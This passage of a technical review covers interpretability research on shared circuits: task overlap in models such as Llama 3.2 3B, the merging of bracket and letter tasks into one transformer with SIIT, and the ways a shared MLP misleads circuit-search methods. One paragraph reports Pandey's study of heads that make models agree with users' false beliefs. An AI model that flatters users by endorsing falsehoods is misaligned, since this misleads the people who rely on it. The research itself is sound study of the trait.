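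Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, studied more obviously similar tasks in GPT-2 small: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. Four heads mattered for all three tasks, and removing any one of them from the circuit lowered performance by 28% to 79%, depending on the head and the task. Removing the MLP in layer 9 lowered it by more than 90%. One head detects neighbouring members of a sequence, two others pass on the most recent member, and the MLP seems to be mainly responsible for finding the next one. This fits the idea that the model handles "three" and "March" through the same steps.

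Mondorf and colleagues trained a small encoder-decoder transformer on ten string-editing operations and looked for a circuit for each at the level of single activations. The circuits for echo (copy a string and repeat its last symbol), repeat and swap also did well at plain copying. Copy and echo give the same output except at the end, which makes this result less impressive, so Mondorf and colleagues also scored the circuits only at positions where the correct outputs differ. They also used set operations such as union to combine circuits into subnetworks that explained the model's behaviour on further tasks.

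In all three studies, the researchers chose tasks they expected to share steps. To tell whether a shared component reflects a shared step, researchers also need to study largely unrelated tasks.

### Unrelated tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) did this for six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), the easy science exam questions in ARC, and the challenging ones. They used five models of about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

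They found and tested the circuits as follows:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they made a corrupted prompt with a different answer, and scored each component by how much swapping in its corrupted activation would affect the right answer. Real swaps would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, using two methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching).
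2. The top 10% of components formed the circuit for that example.
3. Components that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the circuit for the task.
4. They set the task's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples, both for that task and for the other five.

They then repeated everything with individual MLP neurons instead of components.

To measure consistency, they asked how much of an average example's circuit also belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing task B's circuit. The specificity gap for A is

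Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

If each task has its own circuit, removing task A's circuit should hurt performance on A much more than removing another task's circuit does. If the gap is zero, both removals hurt performance on A equally.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
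| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

A task's circuit uses much the same components from one example to the next, but many of those components also appear in the circuits of other tasks. With EAP-IG, the circuits of different tasks had an average pairwise Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits for the two ARC tasks overlapped most, as expected, but the addition circuit also shared many components with those for science questions.

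Some of this overlap results from how the circuits are selected. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks, so a 10% circuit contains 24 components. EAP-IG ranks the MLP blocks above nearly all the heads, so these circuits are mostly MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, which gives a minimum Jaccard index of 0.85. Boolean logic and the indirect-object task had identical circuits in the Gemma models. Setting about twenty of the 26 MLP blocks to zero will also ruin almost any task, so the specificity gap can hardly differ from zero.

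Llama 3.2 3B is a fairer test, because a 10% circuit can include 70 components and the model has only 28 MLP blocks. The circuits for two tasks typically shared about 30 components, and each had 20 to 30 others. The specificity gap was still about zero (−0.6 points). But each circuit contained at least half of the model's MLP blocks, so the objection about general damage to the model still applies, though less strongly.

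Li and Subramani partly avoided this problem in a further experiment. They took pairs of circuits, this time including only the components that appeared for every example, and separately removed the shared components and those exclusive to each circuit. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a circuit's exclusive components mostly hurt other tasks about as much as its own. The exception was again addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%. So at least one of the six tasks has components largely to itself.

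The choice of attribution method also affected which components were in a circuit, more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of only 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. RelP circuits overlapped less across tasks (about 0.38), but removing them did little more damage than removing random components of the same kinds.

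By contrast, most tasks shared few important neurons. The two ARC tasks overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56, but no other pair of tasks in any model had an index above 0.19. Low overlap is weak evidence by itself, since even two examples of the same task share few important neurons. The specificity gap is better evidence, because removing a task's own neurons hurt it far more than removing another task's neurons. The exception was the indirect-object task, where removing the task's own neurons left accuracy unchanged.

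Sparse autoencoder units behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Li and Subramani tested them. Their average specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and their consistency was 17.3%, compared with 9.4%. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition.

All these models are small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a larger one, Gemma 3 12B, and reports that the circuits for any two of its tasks share about half or more of their components. Circuits found from two halves of one task's data overlapped at least as much as circuits for two different tasks, so noise does not explain the result. However, these tasks all involve judging a text, so they are more similar to each other than addition is to science questions.

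### What do the shared parts do?

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total. Li and Subramani suggest that these do general work such as storing knowledge or turning tokens into a more useful form, but did not study them.

They did look at where the three shared heads direct their attention at the end of a prompt, using 16 prompts per task:

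| Head | Attention to the marker that begins the text | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 10 | 76% | 10% |
| Layer 9, head 21 | 42% | 39% |
| Layer 15, head 18 | 14% | 74% |

The head in layer 4 is an attention sink, meaning it mostly attends to a token that carries no information about the task. The head in layer 15 puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in the indirect-object task, so it seems to find whatever matters in the prompt. The head in layer 9 attends unusually strongly to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. These attention patterns show where each head reads, but not what it does with the information.

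### A common algorithm or general-purpose parts?

Merullo et al., Lan et al. and Mondorf et al. take overlap between two tasks' circuits as a sign that the tasks share part of an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component may belong to both circuits only because every task needs it. The circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, and it's hard to think of an algorithm that those tasks share.

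The first reading fits the attention heads in the earlier studies fairly well. General-purpose parts would not explain why Merullo and colleagues could repair one task by making it work like the other. They also point out that the published circuit for a "greater than" task in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the indirect-object circuit. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) finds that similar tasks share many of what it calls lexical task heads, while unrelated tasks often use different ones.

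In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) ranked the attention heads of twelve models on two tasks: judging whether a statement is false, and responding to a user who believes something false. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same for both tasks, including 13 of 15 in Gemma 2 2B. When Pandey replaced the first task with one that did not involve judging correctness, 5 of the 15 still matched, compared with about one expected by chance. Some heads therefore seem to rank highly for many tasks, but most of the overlap seems to depend on both tasks involving a judgment of correctness.

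Pandey also found that a shared head can do different things in different tasks. When the user's view was a matter of opinion, many of the same heads were important, but they wrote to the residual stream in a direction nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B made the model agree with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, but barely changed its accuracy at judging facts (69% to 70%), so only one of the tasks depended on them, although they ranked highly on both. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) separates two ways a shared head's role could change with the task, neither of which would show up in a count of shared heads: the head could respond to different facts in the prompt, or its output could affect later components differently.

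For MLP blocks, the evidence favours Li and Subramani. Unrelated tasks share these blocks, which make up most of what all six tasks have in common in Llama 3.2 3B. But a "general-purpose" block might do the same job for every task, or it might use different neurons to do different jobs for different tasks. Li and Subramani mention both possibilities. Their neuron results suggest that the second is at least partly true, because removing a task's neurons mostly harms that task, even though the tasks share the blocks that contain those neurons.

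However, circuits in the same model don't always overlap much. To check that their methods could detect a real difference between circuits, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on two rules, with a token at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. One rule required copying a token from the prompt, and the other required recalling an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer, while recalling the table depended on the MLPs in those layers. The edges of the two circuits in these six models had a Jaccard index of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone, while repeated runs on one rule gave 0.79. The models had only four layers with four heads each, and they weren't trained to keep the rules separate. So training a small transformer on two tasks doesn't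 guarantee that their circuits will share an MLP.

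## How are several circuits trained into one transformer so that they share an MLP?

To make two circuits share an MLP, researchers can assign both circuits to it, then train the transformer to follow that assignment. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, did this with SIIT, the training method behind InterpBench. They hoped that the shared MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, which would make the models a good test for sparse autoencoders.

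They worked in four steps:

1. Write a high-level model for one simple task.
2. Train it into a transformer by itself, to confirm that attention heads and MLPs can carry out its steps.
3. Combine several of these high-level models into one.
4. Train a new transformer to follow the combined model, with some MLPs assigned to more than one task.

Gupta and colleagues point out that merging tasks also produces more models without writing new tasks. Four tasks allow eleven combinations (six pairs, four triples and all four together), and the 85 RASP tasks in InterpBench would allow 3,570 pairs.

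### Four small tasks

Two of the tasks use strings of brackets, and the other two use strings of the letters a, b and c. In all four, the transformer answers at every position, using only the tokens up to that point:

| Task | Question at each position | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket balancer | Is the string so far balanced? | ( ) ) ( | no no no yes no no |
| Left greater | Are there more opening than closing brackets so far? | ( ) ) ( | yes yes yes no no no |
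| Duplicate remover | Is this letter the same as the one just before? | a a b c c a b c | a _ b c _ a b c |
| Unique extractor | Has this letter appeared before? | a a b c c a b c | a _ b c _ _ _ _ |

The bracket balancer applies two tests to the running total. The elevation test requires the total to end at zero, and the horizon test requires it never to drop below zero. In the example, the total returns to zero after the sixth bracket, but the answer is "no" because the fifth bracket took it to −1.

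A transformer can check whether brackets are balanced by alternating attention heads and MLPs. An attention head averages its inputs, so if opening brackets count as +1 and closing ones as −1, a head can compute the running total divided by the number of brackets so far. An MLP can then test whether that number is zero and whether it is negative. In the next layer, another head can detect whether it was negative at any position so far, and another MLP can combine that result with the test for zero.

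Random strings make a poor training set for this task. Only 429 of the 16,384 possible strings of 14 brackets are balanced, so a transformer could be right 97% of the time by calling every string unbalanced. Anders and Garriga-Alonso give a figure of about 99%, which would be correct for somewhat longer strings.

Most interchange interventions on random strings would also have no effect. For example, swapping the result of the horizon test changes the verdict on the whole string only if the base string passes the elevation test and the two strings differ on the horizon test. This happens in about 6% of pairs of random 14-bracket strings.

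Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built the training set from four equal groups, according to which tests a string passes. Their list of the groups seems to contain a mistake, because it gives balanced strings and strings that pass both tests as separate groups, and these are the same strings. They presumably meant the fourth group to fail both tests. In that case, 25% of these swaps change the verdict, compared with about 31% if half the strings really were balanced. Either version is much better than random strings. For the other three tasks, random strings are good enough.

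The two letter tasks come from InterpBench, but Anders and Garriga-Alonso wrote new circuits for them by hand instead of using the ones Tracr compiled. They had reviewed the InterpBench models available at the time and found that some tasks didn't work as intended, while others only required memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including the two letter tasks. They also wanted every task to have a categorical answer at each position, as next-token prediction does in language models. This ruled out two of the five because they output fractions.

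### Merging the datasets

A merged model has to read both kinds of string and know which task to do. Anders and Garriga-Alonso explain the procedure with a bracket task whose strings have 10 tokens and a letter task whose strings have 15. Each task numbers its tokens separately:

| Number | Bracket task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | padding | padding |
| 2 | ( | a |
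| 3 | ) | b |
| 4 | not used | c |

The merged dataset keeps these numbers, so token 2 means "(" in one task and "a" in the other. To tell the transformer which task it is doing, each string begins with an extra token, the task ID, which is 0 for brackets and 1 for letters. The bracket strings also get five padding tokens at the end, so that every string has 16 tokens:

```
brackets:  0 | 0 2 2 3 3 2 3 2 3 3 | 1 1 1 1 1
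letters:   1 | 0 2 2 3 4 4 2 3 4 2 2 3 3 4 2
```

The difference in length also affects the loss. If a batch has equally many strings of each kind and the loss is a plain average over all non-padding tokens, the bracket task supplies 10/(10 + 15) = 40% of the loss and the letter task supplies 60%. The letter task then has more influence on training just because its strings are longer. Averaging over the tokens in each string first, and then over the strings, gives each task half. Anders and Garriga-Alonso avoided the problem in their own models by using 15-token strings for every task.

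### Combining the high-level models

The combined high-level model contains the high-level models of all the tasks and a correspondence listing what each component of the transformer must represent for each task. Each of the transformer's dimensions, such as its width and number of layers, is the largest that any single task needs. Anders and Garriga-Alonso let the circuits share MLPs but not attention heads, and assigned one spare head to read the task ID.

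For each input, the combined model does the following:

1. It separates the task ID from the rest of the string.
2. It runs every task's high-level model on the string, whatever the task ID is, and stores all the intermediate values.
3. For each component of the transformer, it stacks together the values that the component has to carry for the different tasks.
4. If training calls for an interchange intervention on that component, it replaces the whole stack with the stack from the source input.
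5. It unpacks the stacks and runs every task's high-level model again with the values they contain.
6. It uses the task ID to choose which task's output to return.

Running everything twice works around a limitation of the software they used, and Anders calls the procedure messy. But the stacking is essential because swapping an MLP's output in the transformer replaces everything the MLP computed, for every task. The high-level model has to make the same replacement, or its output would be the wrong target.

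To see how this works, take a model that merges the bracket balancer with the duplicate remover. Suppose that one MLP carries two values at each position: "below", which is 1 if the running total of brackets is below zero there, and "repeat", which is 1 if the letter is the same as the one before. The base string is "(())" and the source string is ")(()". Both values exist for both strings, because the duplicate remover reads token 2 as "a" and token 3 as "b":

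| String | Tokens | below | repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ( ) | 2 2 3 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Source, ) ( | 3 2 2 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

Without a swap, the balancer's output for the base is "no no no yes". Replacing the stack brings in a total that was below zero at the first position, so the last answer changes to "no". The "repeat" values also change, but this has no effect because the task ID selects the balancer's output.

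If the base instead has the same four tokens with the task ID for letters, it means "a a b b", and the duplicate remover normally outputs "a _ b _". The same swap replaces its "repeat" values with those from a string of brackets, and the output becomes "a a _ b". The transformer has to reproduce this result too, so its shared MLP must compute which tokens repeat even when the input is brackets and the output doesn't depend on repeats.

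The combined model also handles heads that belong to only one task. When training swaps one of the balancer's heads on a letter string, the high-level output stays the same because the duplicate remover doesn't use that head's values. The loss then rises if the transformer's output changes. For letter strings, the ordinary IIT loss therefore trains the head to have no effect on the answer, as the strictness loss does for components outside every circuit.

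### Swaps between tasks with different vocabularies

A cross-task swap can leave the correct output undefined when one task has tokens that the other lacks. For example, suppose the base is the letter string "a b c c" (tokens 2 3 4 4) and the source is any string of brackets. If the swap replaces the output of the head that reads the task ID, the combined model should treat 2 3 4 4 as brackets and decide whether they balance, but the bracket task has no token 4.

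Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered three solutions. Swapping only between strings of the same task would avoid the problem, but then the task ID would never change in a swap, so training could not assign a head to read it. Merging only tasks with vocabularies of the same size would limit which tasks they could use. They chose to replace each unknown token with a random one from the task's own vocabulary, leaving out padding and the start marker. Each 4 in the example therefore becomes a 2 or a 3:

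| Replacement | Read as | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 3 2 2 | ( ( | no |
| 2 3 2 3 | | yes |
| 2 3 3 2 | ) ( | no |
| 2 3 3 3 | ) ) | no |

This lets training continue but adds noise to the target, because the transformer receives the 4s themselves and has no information about which replacements the high-level model drew. For this string, its best answer is "no", which is right three times out of four. 99.7% of random 14-letter strings contain at least one c, so most swaps that make the model treat letters as brackets involve some randomness. A transformer that had learned both circuits perfectly could still score below 100% interchange intervention accuracy on these swaps.

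Swaps in the opposite direction are unaffected, since both vocabularies contain tokens 2 and 3. Merging the two bracket tasks, or the two letter tasks, doesn't cause the problem either.

### Changes to SIIT

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed the training method. Instead of the three updates per batch that Gupta and colleagues used, the new version adds the three parts of the loss together and makes a single update:

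L_total = 0.4 · L_behaviour + 1 · L_IIT + 0.4 · L_strict

Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update worked worse than three, and Anders got the same result with standard settings. He was not happy with three updates, because each one moves the weights towards the minimum of a different loss, and what researchers want is a minimum of all three together. He suspected that the problem lay in the memory of the optimizer, Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and another running average v of its square, and uses both to set the step:

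m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step ∝ m / √v

An average like this covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) updates. At the default β₂ of 0.999, a few large gradients keep a weight's steps small for about a thousand updates. Anders lowered β₂ to 0.9, which shortens this to about ten updates, and left β₁ at its default of 0.9. Training with a single update then converged. This result fits his explanation but doesn't show why averaging over fewer updates helps.

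Another change concerns components outside every circuit. The original strictness loss swaps one of them at a time, which could miss heads that back each other up. Suppose that the answer stays right as long as at least one of two unused heads has its normal output. Swapping either head alone then has no effect, even though the model relies on the pair. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore swap each unused component with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. With two unused heads, each of the four possible cases comes up a quarter of the time:

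| Heads swapped | Two heads whose effects cancel | Two heads that back each other up |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | right | right |
| First only | wrong | right |
| Second only | wrong | right |
| Both, from the same source | right | wrong |

The middle column describes nodes B and C in the 3x + 2 example, whose effects cancel when both come from the same run. Swapping both at once would never expose them, so the random procedure needs to swap single components sometimes, which it rarely does when there are many unused components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe backup behaviour as a possible flaw in the original method, but they did not measure how often it occurred with or without the change.

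The behaviour loss also has a lower weight, 0.4 instead of 1. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that the behaviour and strictness losses both reward right answers, but the behaviour loss encourages the transformer to use all its components, while the strictness loss discourages it from using the ones outside the circuit. They gave the two losses equal weights and kept the sum (0.8) below the weight of the IIT loss because they considered matching the high-level model the hardest part of training.

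They also lowered the learning rate steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 instead of keeping it at 0.001. Finally, they changed the check on interchange intervention accuracy to test every component in the correspondence and average the results, rather than test one randomly chosen component per validation batch. A badly trained component is therefore less likely to go unnoticed.

Gupta and colleagues adopted the single update, the shorter memory, the random subsets and the falling learning rate for the 69 models that they later added to InterpBench, and report that the single update made training more stable. Their new duplicate remover reached 100% on ordinary accuracy and on swaps inside and outside the circuit. A model that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92% on swaps inside the circuit and 99.62% on swaps outside it. Some of these models may have fallen just short of 100% because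 their training was allowed to end early. *Add new models*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a settings file for a model that checks whether numbers are squares, which sets the threshold for ending training early at 99.9% and the loss weights at 0.4, 1 and 0.4. Each of these models does a single task, so they support the changes to SIIT but provide little evidence of how well merging works.

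Anders released the *polysemantic-benchmarks* collection (2024) under the user name evanhanders, with the single-task models first and the merged ones a day or two later. The single-task models are tiny compared with GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. At four bytes per weight, the left-greater model's 10.8 kB file has room for about 2,700 weights, and the unique extractor's 161 kB file has room for about 40,000.

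### Does a shared MLP have polysemantic neurons?

The labels of a merged model identify which MLP carries out a step for each task, but not which neurons inside it do so. Makou and colleagues' small transformers mostly used separate components for two rules when nothing forced the rules to share them. SIIT can force two tasks into one MLP, but the transformer may still use different neurons for each.

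For example, suppose that an MLP has to pass on b ("below") and r ("repeat"), each of which is 0 or 1. Two neurons are enough, and there are at least two ways to use them:

| b | r | Separate neurons (b and r) | Mixed neurons (b + r and b − r + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

If n₁ and n₂ are the two neurons in the mixed version, then b = (n₁ + n₂ − 1)/2 and r = (n₁ − n₂ + 1)/2. The MLP's last matrix and its constant term can do this arithmetic, so the MLP's output can be the same in both versions. SIIT swaps that output only as a whole, so both versions have the same loss and the same accuracy on every swap, although only the mixed neurons are polysemantic.

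Anders and Garriga-Alonso knew that their method did not settle this. They could have assigned the tasks' variables to directions that overlap on a few neurons, but they wanted polysemantic neurons to arise from training, as they do in language models. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model seemed to respond to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Building the merged models took up the whole project, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso had no time to check whether the neurons in those models also responded to several patterns.

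Superposition is even less likely, because the features must outnumber the dimensions and rarely be active together. Merging two small tasks adds only a handful of values, so Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggest merging many tasks or using a narrower residual stream. How many tasks one MLP can take is an open question. Anders and Garriga-Alonso assume that the number of features it can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, but a task may need more than one feature.

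The cross-task swaps that make it possible to train a task-ID head also discourage one of the simplest kinds of polysemantic neuron, which carries b when the string consists of brackets and r when it consists of letters. Since each string belongs to only one task, later layers could use the task ID to interpret such a neuron, and it would never cause an error in ordinary use. But if a swap replaces the MLP's output on a letter string with its output on a bracket string, later layers will treat the neuron's value as r when it is really b. The high-level model uses the r that it computed from the brackets, so the two models' outputs will often disagree, which training penalises. The swaps still allow mixed neurons like those in the table, which carry information about both values on every input.

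Looking at which strings activate a neuron would not be a reliable test. A neuron that carries r responds to "a a", but it may also respond to "( (", because both consist of token 2 twice. It would look polysemantic while doing only one job. Ablating neurons task by task avoids this mistake, since a neuron that only detects repeated tokens has no effect on whether brackets balance. The test could go as follows:

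1. Run the model on validation strings from one task. Replace the activation of one neuron in the shared MLP with its value on another string from the same task, and record how much accuracy falls.
2. Do the same for every neuron and every task, which gives each neuron one score per task.
3. Ablate the neurons with the highest scores for one task all at once, and measure the accuracy on every task. This can reveal neurons that back each other up, which single ablations may miss.
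4. Repeat the test on models trained from different random seeds.

The replacement should come from the same task because a value from another task could break the model just by being unusual.

Ablation would give clearly different results for the two versions in the table. Ablating the separate neuron that carries b harms the bracket task but not the letter task, whereas ablating either mixed neuron harms both. Suppose, for simplicity, that b and r are independent and each is 1 half the time, and that the experimenter fixes the first mixed neuron at its average value of 1. The MLP then outputs ½ for both b and r whenever they are equal, so both values are lost on half the inputs.

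If two merged tasks share a step, a neuron that matters for both may not be polysemantic. The bracket balancer and the left-greater task both use the running total of brackets, so a neuron that matters for both may only carry that total. The same ambiguity applies to the two letter tasks, since both compare letters. The bracket balancer and the duplicate remover have no obvious step in common, so a neuron that mattered for both would be much better evidence of polysemanticity.

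## What makes a shared MLP or attention head harder to interpret?

When two circuits share a component, an interpretability method can make two new errors. It can mix the circuits together, or it can separate them correctly but miss what the shared component does for each task. Both errors are easy to see in a small invented model.

### Two circuits that meet in one MLP

Suppose a two-layer transformer does two tasks, A and B. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 1.3 is the fourth head in the second layer, and MLP 0 is the MLP in the first layer.

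- Circuit A consists of heads 0.0 and 1.1 and MLP 0.
- Circuit B consists of heads 0.2 and 1.3 and MLP 0.

The circuits contain five components in total and share one, so their Jaccard index is 1/5. Suppose a method has to find circuit A and returns all five components. Its recall, the share of A's components that it found, is 3/3 = 1. Its precision, the share of its answer that belongs to A, is 3/5. The scores for B are the same. If the benchmark compared the answer with both circuits combined, the answer would get a perfect score, so the benchmark has to grade each task separately.

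Combining the edges of two circuits that share an MLP can also create false routes. Leaving aside edges from the input and to the output, circuit A has the edges 0.0 → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → 1.1, while circuit B has 0.2 → MLP 0 and MLP 0 → 1.3. The circuits share no edges, but a graph with all four edges contains four routes through the MLP, and two of them (0.0 → MLP 0 → 1.3 and 0.2 → MLP 0 → 1.1) belong to neither task. Joining two circuits with no component in common would not create any false routes.

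Ablating one component at a time gives these results:

| Ablated component | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0.0 or 1.1 | fails | works |
| Head 0.2 or 1.3 | works | fails |
| MLP 0 | fails | fails |

The last row would look the same whether MLP 0 did one computation that both tasks need or two unrelated ones. With zero ablation, it would also look the same if the MLP only supplied a constant that both later heads rely on.

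An experimenter can learn more from interchange interventions by choosing the inputs carefully. Suppose task A needs the value f_A from the MLP and task B needs f_B. The experimenter takes two strings from task B that have the same f_A but different f_B, and swaps the MLP's output between them. If the answer changes as the program for B predicts, then task B depends on something other than f_A, and the MLP is not just passing one value to both tasks. This works in a benchmark because the experimenter knows both values, whereas in a language model they would have to guess them. Even in a benchmark, the swap replaces the MLP's whole output, so it doesn't show which neurons carry which value.

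### An active neuron that a task doesn't use

Suppose MLP 0 has two neurons, n₁ = f_A + f_B and n₂ = f_A, where f_A and f_B are never negative. Task A uses the value of n₂, and task B uses n₁ − n₂. The last two columns of the table show these values after the experimenter sets n₁ to zero.

| f_A | f_B | n₁ | n₂ | A's reading | B's reading | A's reading, n₁ ablated | B's reading, n₁ ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
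| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −2 |

Neuron 1 fires whenever either value is above zero, so a researcher who looked only at which inputs activate it would assign it to both circuits. But task A's readout doesn't use neuron 1, so ablating the neuron leaves that readout unchanged.

Neuron 2 is misleading in the opposite way. It fires only for f_A, so it seems to belong to task A alone, but task B needs it to cancel the f_A in neuron 1. Without neuron 2, B's readings in the three rows would be 2, 3 and 5 instead of 0, 3 and 3. An experimenter would miss this error if f_A were zero on every test string for task B. That is less likely in the merged models of Anders and Garriga-Alonso, because their training makes a shared MLP compute every task's values on every string.

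No single neuron in this example can be ablated to break task A and leave task B working. A direction can. If we write the two activations as a vector (n₁, n₂), then

(n₁, n₂) = f_A · (1, 1) + f_B · (1, 0)

Subtracting f_A · (1, 1) leaves (f_B, 0), so the readout for task A is zero and the readout for task B is still f_B. Component-level scores don't capture this separation, because MLP 0 belongs to both circuits regardless of how its neurons contribute to each task. A shared MLP therefore tests methods that look for directions in a way that it doesn't test methods that rank whole components.

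A sparse autoencoder passes the test if it learns the directions (1, 1) and (1, 0). This should be easiest when f_A and f_B are rarely above zero together, because the activations then lie along two lines. When both are usually above zero, the activations fill the space between the lines, and favoring sparse descriptions helps less in finding the two directions. A merged model that computes every task's values on every string may be closer to this second case.

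Distributed alignment search instead looks for directions by learning a rotation of the activations, so that swapping one rotated coordinate between two inputs changes the output as the high-level model predicts. Swapping n₂ works perfectly for task A alone, as does swapping the coordinate along (1, −1) for task B alone. But the coordinates of a rotation must be at right angles, and these two directions are not, so no single rotation suits both tasks. Swapping n₂ to change f_A also changes the value used for task B. A researcher who tested each task separately would get a perfect score on both and miss the interference.

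A third approach, which *DUNE* (2026) describes for image models, is to split the neuron itself. For each image, the method records how much each unit in the previous layer contributes to the neuron. It then clusters these patterns and builds one new unit per cluster, so that the new units add up exactly to the original neuron. On neuron 1, it would ideally produce one unit for f_A and another for f_B. Because the clustering depends on the neuron's inputs, it would not show that task A uses neither unit. Exact reconstruction is also not evidence that the split is right, since any set of units that adds up to n₁ has that property.

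### When a search merges two circuits

Returning the union of two circuits is a mistake that established search methods make on language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports an experiment that deliberately provokes it. The four tasks are the indirect-object task, adding two numbers, naming the object in a given box (entity binding), and continuing a repeated sequence of names. For each pair of tasks, the experiment had three steps:

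1. Make three datasets of 600 prompts: one from each task, and one with half from each.
2. Run a circuit search on each dataset and keep the top 5% of the model's edges. The main method was EAP-IG, with its gradient estimates averaged over all prompts.
3. Test each circuit on 200 new prompts from each task.

The faithfulness score was

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the ablated model scores 0. Scores can also fall outside this range.

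In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuits had the following scores. Each cell gives the score on the first task, then on the second:

| Pair of tasks | Task's own circuit | Other task's circuit | Circuit from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, entity binding | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.12, −0.17 | 0.92, 0.70 |
| Addition, indirect object | 0.92, 1.06 | 0.15, 0.04 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Addition, sequences | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.34 | 0.90, 0.73 |
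| Entity binding, indirect object | 0.60, 1.06 | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Entity binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.74 | −0.12, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Indirect object, sequences | 1.06, 0.74 | 0.27, 0.50 | 0.94, 0.78 |

The circuits for addition and entity binding are nearly useless for each other's task, yet the circuit from the mixture does both. Its scores alone give no reason to suspect that it combines two mechanisms. Faithfulness depends on whether the remaining edges are sufficient, so including edges that serve another task does not lower a circuit's faithfulness.

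The mixed circuit has as many edges as each single-task circuit, so it can't include every edge from both. In the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding, 28% of the edges occur in both tasks' own circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It contains 43% of the addition circuit's edges but matches that circuit's score of 0.92, so more than half of the addition circuit was apparently unnecessary for that score. Entity binding's own circuit scored lower than all three mixed circuits, which suggests that the ranking of edges is fairly rough.

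The search also merged the circuits in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for sequences scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Even when only 30% of the prompts came from the indirect-object task, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the score of that task's own circuit. A slower method that ablates each edge directly gave a similar result on this pair, so errors in the gradient estimates don't fully explain the merging.

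With EAP, a cruder gradient method, two of the nine pairs were exceptions. In one, each task's own circuit already worked fairly well on the other task. In the other, the circuit found from a mixture of addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone.

The circuits for the four tasks transfer badly between tasks, which suggests that the tasks use different mechanisms. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because circuits found by the same method also transfer imperfectly between versions of one task. In a model with two known circuits, the experimenter could instead count how many of the edges returned by the method belong to each circuit.

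### Sorting the examples before the search

The paper's remedy is to divide the prompts into groups that seem to use the same mechanism and then search for a circuit in each group. It calls this data-driven circuit discovery. The version it tests works as follows:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every edge matters.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only which edges are in the set.
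3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most.
4. Cluster the prompts, using a statistical rule to choose the number of clusters.
5. Run an ordinary circuit search on each cluster.

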